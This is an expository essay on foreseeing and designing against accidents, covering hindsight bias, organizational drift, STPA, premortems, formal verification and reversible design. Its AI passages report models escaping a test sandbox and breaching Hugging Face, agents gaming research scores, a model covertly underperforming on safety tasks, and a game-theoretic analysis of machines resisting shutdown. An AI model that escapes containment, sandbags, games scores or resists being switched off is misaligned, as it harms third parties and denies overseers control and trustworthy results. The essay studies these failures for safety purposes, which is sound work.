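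A more serious difficulty is that anyone who studies a disaster knows how it ended. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a passage about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the background. Others also read one of four possible endings, presented as fact. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the background.

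| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told that this ending happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

The students rated each ending as more likely when they believed it had happened, and the details of the passage they judged relevant also varied with the ending they believed. In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, or as other students who didn't know it had answered. They still overestimated how predictable it had been. With Ruth Beyth, he asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to remember giving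 higher probabilities than they actually had to events they thought had happened.

An investigator reading old memos after an accident has the same problem as the students who knew the ending. The memo about the seals or the valve stands out, and the memos about dangers that never led to anything do not. Suppose an organization receives 200 serious warnings a year, and one of them describes the accident that will happen. Almost everyone who looks back after the accident will read only that warning, but a manager who stopped work for every warning would have been wrong 199 times out of 200.

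However, Boisjoly's memo and the Davis-Besse memo were both written before the accidents and describe the danger in specific terms, so somebody did know at the time, as Kroll and colleagues say. It is unclear whether the people who made the decisions could have told these warnings from the others. Kroll and colleagues make a useful point that avoids much of this problem: permission to raise a concern does not by itself change the outcome, and it matters whether the organization has agreed beforehand to treat such a concern as decisive. If that rule was written in advance, investigators can check whether people followed it without knowing how things turned out.

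### OpenAI's summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environment during cybersecurity tests and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, together with a longer technical report.

| Date | Who knew what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
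| Late May | An internal team saw models under test reaching the internet and communicating with one another, both without permission | The information did not reach the leaders who would handle the July response |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerted staff, who traced suspicious activity to the models' unauthorized communication | On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop |
| July 4 to 8 | An internal service failed, and the security team opened an incident on July 5 | The team repaired the service and removed some weaknesses, and testing resumed |
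| July 8 to 13 | Nobody at OpenAI knew that the models were attacking Hugging Face | The tests continued |
| July 16 and 17 | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected |
| July 19 to 21 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected its models to the breach on July 20 | OpenAI began stopping the tests, notified Hugging Face and announced its role |

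*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports the June alert, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports the contact on July 17.

This timeline contains two different failures. The observation in May was not shared. By July 5, at least two groups of employees had seen the models communicating, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response that week did not know about it or understand how much it mattered. They treated the failed service as a problem to repair. The June alert reached people who could have intervened, but they judged that they didn't need to.

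OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." The caveat about hindsight is fair, because in May nobody had been harmed and models that look for shortcuts in their tests were nothing new. OpenAI says it has found and fixed many cases of reward hacking. Staff who see such behavior regularly may come to treat another instance as routine, a pattern called normalization of deviance, but the published evidence does not show that this happened here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research cannot fill this gap, because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, after the early decisions had been made.

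Even so, this failure was easier to recognize without hindsight than *Challenger* was. The tests were supposed to keep the models off the internet, and a team knew in May that the models had reached it. Staff could have recognized from this that something was wrong, without predicting an attack on another company. A rule to stop the test after any such escape would have required no forecast, and pausing an internal test is less disruptive than postponing a space launch.

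The slow flow of information did more harm because the agents worked quickly. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work against Hugging Face within 13 hours. The observation from May had not reached the right people after more than five weeks. Human control failed partly because the people who first noticed the problem were not responsible for responding to it.

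### Are AI developers drifting?

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are subject to the same drift that Vaughan found at NASA. They describe four mechanisms, drawing on *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, so that people who urge caution have to prove their case.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
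- Structural secrecy, Vaughan's term, keeps information from the people who need it because of ordinary divisions of labor and layers of reporting, even if nobody hides anything.
- Independent oversight erodes as regulators come to trust and depend on the companies they regulate.

The 737 MAX illustrates the last of these. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee, and a congressional investigation found that the agency's managers had overruled their own engineers. Barkett and colleagues see a close parallel in AI, where companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they passed.

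The evidence is strongest for structural secrecy, since the OpenAI incident is almost a textbook case of it. For production pressure, it is easy to show that the companies compete intensely but much harder to show that competition has reversed the burden of proof inside them. To support the second claim, Barkett and colleagues mostly cite analyses of competition, not records of particular decisions. They also cite researchers who resigned because they thought their companies put products ahead of safety. The researchers' testimony is relevant, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of staff.

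A good record is some evidence of safety, though often much less than people think, so Barkett and colleagues go too far when they call it logically invalid to infer safety from past success. *Challenger*'s last launch followed 24 successful shuttle flights. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other information should have given the next flight a 1 in 26 chance of failure. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission, NASA managers put the risk at about 1 in 100,000. They drew far more confidence from the record than 24 flights could support. An AI company with a few years of deployments and no catastrophe can make the same mistake, particularly if its next model is much more capable than those it has already deployed.

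Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that three disasters cannot show how often drift ends in disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, which investigators rarely do for an organization that drifted for years without an accident. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including aviation and nuclear power, and take this as evidence that drift is a general feature of organizations under pressure. But if drift is also present in industries with good safety records, finding it at an AI company is weak evidence of how close that company is to a catastrophe.

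Barkett and colleagues concede several other limits. The full evidence of normalization appears only after a failure, so for now they can say no more than that conditions in AI are consistent with it. Resignations and revised safety policies are equally consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. An engineer can measure the erosion of a rubber ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning sign. AI developers also discuss these dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, although Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough while the incentives stay the same.

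They propose a way to tell learning from drift before a disaster. Researchers could collect every revision of the companies' safety policies and compare the dates with other events. Revisions that follow new safety information and make the limits more precise or stricter would suggest learning, while revisions that follow competitors' releases and make the wording more permissive would suggest drift. After the July incident, OpenAI promised tighter isolation for its tests and much more monitoring, which looks like learning by this standard. A better indication will be whether it keeps those precautions when they begin to delay a model that a rival has already matched.

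## Methods for foreseeing more, and how well they work

Several methods are meant to help designers foresee more than they would unaided. Designers use a procedure called STPA to search for dangerous commands, premortems to draw out a team's doubts about a plan, and formal verification to prove that a program meets its specification. AI agents have also begun to do some of this work. The evidence for these methods is uneven, partly because nobody can count the dangers that neither a method nor its users found.

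### STPA on a small example

Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) from her view that accidents are failures of control. It is meant to address incomplete hazard lists and unexpected interactions. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the procedure into four steps. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates the reasoning with a lander whose computer shuts off its thrusters in the air, as probably happened to Mars Polar Lander.

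1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts name the outcomes they want to prevent and the states that could lead to them. Here the loss is a crash, and the hazard is that the engines are off while the lander is still high above the ground. This gives a constraint: the engines must not stop before touchdown.
2. **Control structure.** The analysts draw a diagram of who or what gives commands, and what feedback comes back. The computer commands the engines, and sensors in the legs tell it when the lander has touched down. From this feedback the computer forms a belief about where it is. A full diagram would also include the engineers and managers.
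3. **Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command and ask four standard questions about it.
4. **Causes.** For each unsafe command, they ask why the computer might give it. They also ask how a correct command could fail to take effect, for example because a valve sticks.

For the command to stop the engines, the third step gives:

| Question | Answer for the lander |
|---|---|
| What if the computer does not give the command when it should? | The engines keep running on the ground, and the lander may tip over |
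| What if it gives the command when it should not? | The engines stop in the air, and the lander falls |
| What if it gives the command too early or too late? | A delay of more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown may tip the lander over |
| What if the command lasts too long or ends too soon? | This does not apply, because the command takes effect at once |

Thomas traces the second answer back to the computer wrongly registering that the lander is on the ground, then to the touchdown signal that caused this error, and finally to the vibration of the legs as they unfold. An analyst still needs somebody who knows about the vibration, but asking how a touchdown signal could arrive early would lead the analyst to the sensor engineers, who did know.

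Going through commands is also less work than going through combinations of parts. With 100 commands, analysts have 400 questions to answer, whereas 100 parts can form 161,700 groups of three. However, whether a command is unsafe depends on the circumstances. If ten conditions matter and each can be true or false, they combine in 1,024 ways. The 400 questions then become 409,600, and the analysts again have to choose which ones to consider.

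The fourth step of STPA, building scenarios, relies most on imagination. Thomas (2025) sets out a more formal version in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly because newcomers can get stuck there and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Thomas also warns in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* (2024) that becoming proficient takes training and practice with a qualified instructor, so a poor result may reflect the analyst as much as the method.

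### Comparing STPA with older methods

Anyone who applies STPA to a famous accident knows which cause to look for, so the lander example explains the method but does not test it. A fair test would use analysts who do not know what went wrong. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons the analysts had not heard about an accident involving the system, and only those using STPA found its cause. The Electric Power Research Institute ran a comparison of this kind on a nuclear plant's controls. These comparisons are good evidence, but they test each method on very few accidents, and a method that produces more scenarios has more chances to include the right one.

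Most other comparisons count what each method finds. The Japanese space agency, JAXA, tried STPA on an unmanned spacecraft. Kim, in slides on using the method for subsea equipment, reports that it found everything the fault tree analysis had found, and also design flaws, software errors and hazardous interactions. Leveson and Thomas were among those who published the trial. Kim does not say whether the analysts had seen the fault trees first. If they had, they would be expected to find everything in them.

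In an early use of STPA on the US missile defense system, analysts found so many ways to launch an interceptor by accident that engineers delayed deployment for six months to fix them. This evidence is more persuasive in one respect, because people who knew the system well evidently thought the problems were real and that earlier reviews had missed them.

Leveson and Thomas also write that STPA has found every cause the older methods found, plus many more, and has taken less time. Researchers outside their group have reported more mixed results. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues analyzed a car's collision avoidance system with STPA and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts by imagining that each component fails. The two methods found nearly all the same types of hazard, but STPA found more software errors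 and FMEA found more component failures.

Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods to a train door controller, a braking system and a collision warning system for aircraft. STPA produced more safety requirements for the software but took inexperienced analysts longer. An engineer who has time for two methods would do well to use both. One who has time for only one should probably choose according to the system, with STPA the better choice where software gives most of the commands.

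AI researchers have started to use STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies it to an existing sketch of an argument that an AI agent could not do serious harm inside a company even if it tried. The analysis found possible causes of harm that a less structured review might miss, but there was no independent list of causes to compare them with and no accident to check them against.

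The procedure suits the kind of incident OpenAI had in July 2026. One command its staff could give was to stop the test. The first of the four questions is what happens if nobody gives that command when the models have reached the internet, and in the fourth step the analyst works out what feedback the person responsible would need. An analyst might then have noticed that the team able to see the models' behavior did not report to the people who could act on it. This is easier to see in hindsight, and a company can complete such an analysis and still ignore it.

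### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem to bring out doubts about a plan that people do not voice openly. A leader explains the plan to the team, then announces that the project has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. The leader asks each person in turn for one reason, repeats this until all the reasons have been shared, and then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

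In group discussions, a fact that only one member knows often never comes up, but in a premortem everyone has to read out what they wrote. People may also keep quiet to avoid seeming disloyal, but here their task is to find fault. Klein's method also deliberately uses hindsight. Fischhoff's students thought an outcome more likely once they believed it had happened, and the premortem is meant to make failure seem as easy to explain as if it had already happened, while the team can still prevent it.

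Supporters of the premortem usually cite one experiment, and often describe it incorrectly. Klein wrote in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. His source was *Back to the Future* (1989), by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain briefly described events, and examined the number and kind of reasons they gave. The events were hypothetical, so the reasons could not be checked against real outcomes.

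Mitchell and colleagues separated two features of a premortem, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. When people took the outcome as certain, they gave more reasons for it, and more of those reasons described specific actions and events. Looking back from an imagined future did little by itself. A leader who asks a team why the project *might* fail therefore leaves out the certainty, which seems to be what helps.

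Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, gave 178 people a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticized the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or did none of these. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most, but finding more reasons a plan could fail does not necessarily improve the plan.

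A drop in confidence after a premortem is useful if the team was overconfident, as project teams often are, but would be harmful if the plan was sound. A better test would have some teams revise a plan with a premortem and others revise the same plan without one, then have experts judge the results without knowing which teams had used it. A premortem takes less than an hour, so the weak evidence is not a strong reason to avoid it, but it is a reason not to treat a completed premortem as evidence that a plan is safe.

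### Formal verification

Formal verification addresses the limits of calculation and testing. An engineer writes in mathematical language what a program should do, then proves that the program does it. A computer checks every step of the proof. The proof can cover every possible input, including those that a million test runs might miss. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof for a program written with the proof in mind.

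The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core program of an operating system, which controls what every other program can do. In *seL4*, Gerwin Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do only what its specification allows. This means, among other things, that the kernel never crashes or writes to the wrong part of memory. Testing and ordinary use had already revealed 16 defects, and work on the proof revealed another 144. Writing the kernel took about 2 person-years, and the proof, including the tools for it, took about 20.

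Klein and colleagues' guarantee held only if the hardware worked as described, the compiler translated the C code correctly, and about 600 lines of lower-level code were right. Later work removed some of these conditions. The specification also did not describe how long operations take, so a kernel could satisfy it and still leak information through timing. In 2018, researchers announced that programs could extract secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing.

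*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, reports 16 bugs in three verified systems that ran across several computers. Some of the bugs could crash servers or return wrong results. They came from false assumptions about the parts outside the proof, such as the operating system or the network, and from mistakes in specifications and verification tools, all places where engineers had relied on judgment. The researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

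Specifications can also be wrong in simple ways. Suppose an engineer proves that a sorting program always returns its output in order. A program that always returns an empty list would also meet this specification. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, which is obvious but easy to forget.

STPA can supply some of what a specification needs. Abdulkhaleq, in a doctoral thesis, developed a way to turn the unsafe scenarios from an STPA analysis automatically into formal constraints, and then to verify the software against them. For the lander, the constraint would be:

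always (lander is in the air → computer does not stop the engines)

It is hard to prove that the engines will stop only after touchdown, because the software relies on a stored value that is supposed to mean "touchdown." An engineer could have proved that Mars Polar Lander's program stopped the engines only when that value was set and the lander was below 40 meters. The proof would have been correct, and the lander would still have crashed. To prove the real constraint, the engineer would have had to assume that the value was set only on the ground. Writing that assumption down would at least have given the sensor engineers a chance to object to it.

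### AI agents working toward a score

A computer can check a proof no matter who found it, so a designer could accept one from an AI without trusting the AI. Safety research contains other problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to score.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave AI agents ten such problems. Each was a known fault in small open models, such as deception, flattery or reward hacking, and had several public tests. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault at the same time. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and tried again for up to 48 hours.

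The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares across all the tests for a given fault. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one test and 20 percent on another, the ordinary average is 50 percent, but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent. If it closes none of the gap on one test, its overall score is zero. This discourages an agent from focusing on one test and ignoring the rest. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

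The best methods closed 26 percent of the gap for flattery and 96 percent for reward hacking, with the other faults in between. On all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's result on another test the agents had never seen. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap on these ten faults, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's full alignment training. So a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, at least for faults that people already know how to measure.

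For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. But the researchers could not see their results and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven faults, every human idea failed to score above zero or weakened the model's general abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

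Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* makes the difference between the agents and the human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20 percent. But the best human ideas closed more than half of the gap, so the 20 percent is probably an average over all the human ideas.

Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and these agents did about as well as those that chose their own direction. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes an earlier project that had similar success on a single measured problem. For about $18,000, its agents recovered 97 percent of the performance that a model loses when it learns from a weaker model's answers instead of correct ones.

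Monitors confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods reported in the paper came from these attempts, but Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Judging what is worth checking

People chose the ten faults and the tests for them. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, an agent has nothing to work toward unless someone has thought of a fault and found a way to measure it. The limits on designers described earlier therefore still apply, because someone has to judge which dangers deserve a test.

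Baig, Joren and Benton measured part of this judgment in *TASTE* (August 2026). They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers in the field scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The researchers' initial preferences matched those of colleagues 53 percent of the time, about as often as guessing would. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence, after discussion. They estimated that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time for the 92 pairs that remained.

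The best-performing AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and the others did no better than chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent 19 times out of 20, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The gap between models and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On pairs that answered the same question, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered it more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised scores on those pairs by 17 points. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of the researchers conceded that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of people who had talked, since the models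 worked alone.

The test also measures agreement with experts, who can share a mistake. Nobody carried out the 135 proposals to see which ones were useful. Baig and colleagues also studied why researchers disagreed. The most common reason, in 23 percent of cases, was that they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Another 17 percent of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal. If people find it this hard to agree about the next few months of research, it is hard to say what a model would have to do to show good judgment about dangers further ahead.

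AI models do much better at research decisions when the problem is fixed and the result has a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight AI research tasks, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the uncertainty was wide. Designing a good experiment takes judgment, so the weakness in TASTE does not extend to every kind of judgment. Models in TasteVal can see from each experiment whether they are making progress, which they can't do when writing a research proposal on paper.

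Unreliable judgment becomes more dangerous if AI agents do most of the safety research and people rely on their conclusions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous model is safe, even if no agent intends to deceive. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same mistakes, so people who treat their results as independent evidence will be too confident. Human researchers also share blind spots, but they work more slowly and produce less for others to check.

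Checking AI agents' work is already difficult. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three research projects by AI agents at the organization Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of changes in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The agents also tended to raise the score they had been given in ways that did not serve the task's purpose. A model may also not put in its full effort. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model met about 10 percent of the requirements when a coding task was presented as safety research, and 16 percent when a matching task was presented as work on capabilities.

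One way to use AI despite these weaknesses is to turn more judgments into problems that can be scored. Chen and colleagues suggest a tool that creates a realistic test for a newly discovered fault from a few examples. Agents could then work on that fault as they did on the other ten, but somebody would first have to find those examples and recognize that something is wrong.

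## Designs that depend less on foresight

STPA and similar methods help designers find more dangers, but not all of them. Designers can also build systems that are easier to keep safe when something unexpected happens. For example, a ship with watertight compartments can survive many kinds of damage without its designer having to list everything that might pierce the hull.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

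In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses a controller needs to keep a system within acceptable limits. A controller can be a thermostat, a pilot or a team of operators. Ashby called his result the law of requisite variety, where variety means the number of different possibilities.

Suppose nine faults can occur in a plant, only one result is acceptable, and the operators have three procedures, none of which gives the same result for two different faults. Each procedure, however well designed, can then produce the acceptable result for at most one fault, so the operators can deal with at most three of the nine. To deal with them all, they need nine procedures.

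In practice, one response often works against many disturbances. A driver who brakes may avoid a dog, a child or a fallen tree. A controller therefore needs only as many responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones. If each response gives the same result for up to k disturbances, then:

number of different results ≥ disturbances / (responses × k)

With nine faults, three procedures and k = 3, the minimum is one, so three procedures can be enough. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that a popular version of the law, which requires at least as many responses as disturbances, is not always true, because systems absorb some disturbances passively. It gives the example of a bacterium, which can only speed up or slow down its random movements but still finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment.

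A designer can therefore give the controller more responses or restrict the system. Principia Cybernetica Web recommends giving the controller as much variety as possible, to prepare it for events that nobody can foresee. But the law gives only the number of responses needed, and somebody still has to choose the right one in time. The operators at Three Mile Island could have kept the cooling water flowing, but they cut it back because they misunderstood what was happening. People with limited time and attention also have to learn each extra procedure and tell it apart from the others. Restricting the system avoids this problem because fewer disturbances then need a response.

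### Restricting the system

A safety margin makes a system stronger than its designers think it needs to be. John Roebling planned the cables of the Brooklyn Bridge to be about six times as strong as necessary. In the 1870s, during construction, his son Washington discovered that a contractor had been supplying defective wire, much of which was already in the cables. The engineers could not remove it, but they calculated that the bridge would still be several times as strong as necessary, and they added about 150 wires to each cable. John Roebling had not needed to foresee the fraud, because the margin protected against any moderate loss of strength in the cables, whatever the cause.

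Margins add expense and weight. An airliner six times as strong as necessary would be too heavy to be useful, so regulators generally require airliner structures to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. A margin also protects only against failures that depend on the quantity the designer chose to increase. The Boeing 737 in the Aloha accident could tolerate a 40-inch crack, but this did not help when many small cracks joined into a longer one.

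Designers can sometimes remove a hazard instead of guarding against it. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued for this in a 1978 article called *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. The Bhopal disaster of 1984 became the standard example. About 40 tons of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The chemical was an intermediate product, which the plant stored because this was convenient. Another manufacturer, DuPont, later developed a process that used the chemical almost as soon as it was made. A designer who avoids storing the chemical has to know that it is poisonous, but does not have to predict every way a tank could leak.

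However, a plant without a stock of the chemical has to stop the second stage whenever the first stops, so removing the tank makes the process more tightly coupled. A replacement can also introduce a new hazard. Chlorofluorocarbons became popular in refrigerators around 1930 because the older refrigerants were poisonous or flammable. They made kitchens safer but damaged the ozone layer, a risk nobody had thought to check.

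Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a third way to restrict a system, which is to make it nearly decomposable. The parts of such a system form groups, with strong interactions within each group and only weak ones between groups. Over a short period, each group therefore behaves almost as if the others did not exist.

Simon illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One assembles each watch in a single sequence, and the unfinished watch falls apart if a customer interrupts. The other builds stable units of ten parts, then combines these ten at a time, so an interruption ruins only the unit in progress. If each step has a 1 in 100 chance of being interrupted, the first watchmaker needs an average of about 2.3 million steps per watch, and the second about 1,200.

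Separation also reduces the number of interactions a designer must examine. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts. If the parts are separated into ten groups of ten, the designer has 450 pairs within the groups and 45 pairs of groups to examine, a tenth as many in total.

The *Titanic*'s watertight compartments were only nearly separate. The ship could float with its first four compartments flooded, but the iceberg opened at least five. The walls between compartments were too low, so as the bow sank, water spilled over each wall into the next compartment. OpenAI's models likewise got out of their test environment in July 2026. Separation also gives up the benefits of connection, such as the fuel a chemical plant saves by reusing waste heat.

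### Decisions that people can reverse

All three restrictions have to be in place before anything goes wrong. A designer can also make it easier to change course afterward, which was Collingridge's answer to his own dilemma about controlling technology. He later identified features that make a technology hard to correct, including large units, long construction times, high capital costs and a need for special infrastructure.

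Suppose an electricity company expects demand to grow steadily for ten years. It can build one large power station that takes eight years to finish, or a series of small ones that take two years each. If demand stops growing in the fourth year, the first plan leaves the company with half of a station it may never need, while the second lets it stop ordering new stations. But small stations usually produce more expensive electricity, so if the forecast is right, the company pays extra for flexibility it does not use.

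Gradual deployment applies the same idea to software. A company releases a new version to a small share of its users, watches for trouble, and then expands the release. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers without doing this, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. If it had started with 1 percent of them, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed, and many of them had to be repaired by hand.

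A gradual release reveals only problems that appear soon and on a small scale. It would probably not have revealed how chlorofluorocarbons affect the atmosphere, because the early quantities were too small to cause noticeable damage.

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a broader case for learning from mistakes in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them), and thought societies relied too heavily on anticipation. He argued that most predicted dangers never materialize, so much of the money spent on preventing them is wasted, while general resources such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity help against dangers nobody predicted. He also objected to forbidding anything not yet proved safe, because people often learn what is safe by trying it.

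A calculation shows when Wildavsky is right. Suppose there are 100 equally likely and harmful dangers, and a city can afford either to prevent ten of them or to run an emergency service that halves the damage from any of them. Prevention reduces the expected damage by 10 percent, while the emergency service reduces it by 50 percent. But if one known danger accounts for 80 percent of the expected damage, preventing that one is better. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it.

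The main objection is that people can learn from an error only if they survive it. Suppose a fraction q of all errors is irreversible and catastrophic. The average number of survivable errors before the first catastrophe is:

(1 − q) / q

If 1 error in 1,000 is catastrophic, people can expect 999 lessons first. If half of them are, they can expect one.

This calculation assumes that the lessons do not make a catastrophe less likely. They often do, but only if small errors have the same causes as large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, managers took the site's improving personal injury record as a sign that its processes were safe. Preventing falls and cuts taught them little about preventing explosions. Leveson, who contributed to an official report on the accident, regards workplace safety and the safety of engineered systems as almost totally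 different fields.

### Leveson against resilience engineering

Engineers disagree about how much a system should rely on its operators to handle surprises. Researchers in resilience engineering, including the Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel, argue that a design is always incomplete and that operators keep the system safe by adapting their work to fill the gaps. The software blog Surfing Complexity argues that these adaptations usually help and occasionally contribute to an accident, but investigators see mostly the harmful ones because they arrive only after accidents. Hollnagel therefore recommends studying how everyday work succeeds, an approach he calls Safety-II.

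Leveson considers Safety-II "a giant step backward." She also wants systems to be resilient and flexible, but she thinks designers have to build these properties into the whole system, including its equipment and management. In her experience, industries that rely mainly on operators have many accidents and then blame the operators. She rejects Hollnagel's claim that engineers assume designers can foresee everything that might go wrong. In 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed this, and engineers commonly talk about "unknown unknowns."

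On July 19, 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart over Iowa. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, which moved the rudder and every other control surface. The manufacturer had considered losing all three so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The pilots, helped by an instructor who was a passenger, learned to steer by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, where 184 of the 296 people on board survived the crash landing.

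Resilience engineers can point out that the crew saved those people with a technique no designer had given them. But on Leveson's view, they had to improvise because the designers had run the lines of all three hydraulic systems close together near the tail engine. Manufacturers later added a device to keep fluid in part of the system after similar damage. The crew's method also worked only because the engine controls did not depend on the hydraulics. Investigators concluded that pilots could not practically train for such a landing, so a designer should not count on anyone repeating it.

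Surfing Complexity suggests that both sides are right in their moderate versions, because depending on human adaptation is dangerous but some of it is inevitable. It traces the remaining disagreement to a passage in an unpublished paper, where Leveson argues that engineers can usually predict the behavior that emerges from an engineered system's parts because they know its design. That may be true when engineers have enough time and attention, but Mars Polar Lander's engineers failed to predict its fall even though they already had the information to do so. Operators will therefore sometimes face predictable behavior that nobody predicted, and they need spare time, good instruments and independent controls to deal with it.

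### Machines that are uncertain about their goals

Operators can correct a machine only if it lets them. A machine that pursues a fixed goal may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal while it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes removing this reason by making the machine uncertain about its goal. The machine tries to do what a person wants but does not know exactly what that is, so it can treat the person's decision to switch it off as evidence of what they want.

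The game has one machine, one person and one proposed action, which may be good or bad for the person. The machine moves first and has three options:

1. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, which means announcing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the machine calculates that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once then has an expected value of (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −20) = −2. If the machine defers to a perfect judge, the person allows the action only when it is good, which gives 0.6 × 10 = 6. Deferring is therefore the best option. It remains so if the person makes the wrong choice one time in five:

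(0.6 × 0.8 × 10) + (0.4 × 0.2 × −20) = 3.2

The result changes if the machine is more confident that the action is good.

| What the machine does | Value if the action is good with probability 0.6 | Value if the action is good with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | −2 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defers to a perfect judge | 6 | 9 |
| Defers to a judge who errs one time in five | 3.2 | 6.8 |

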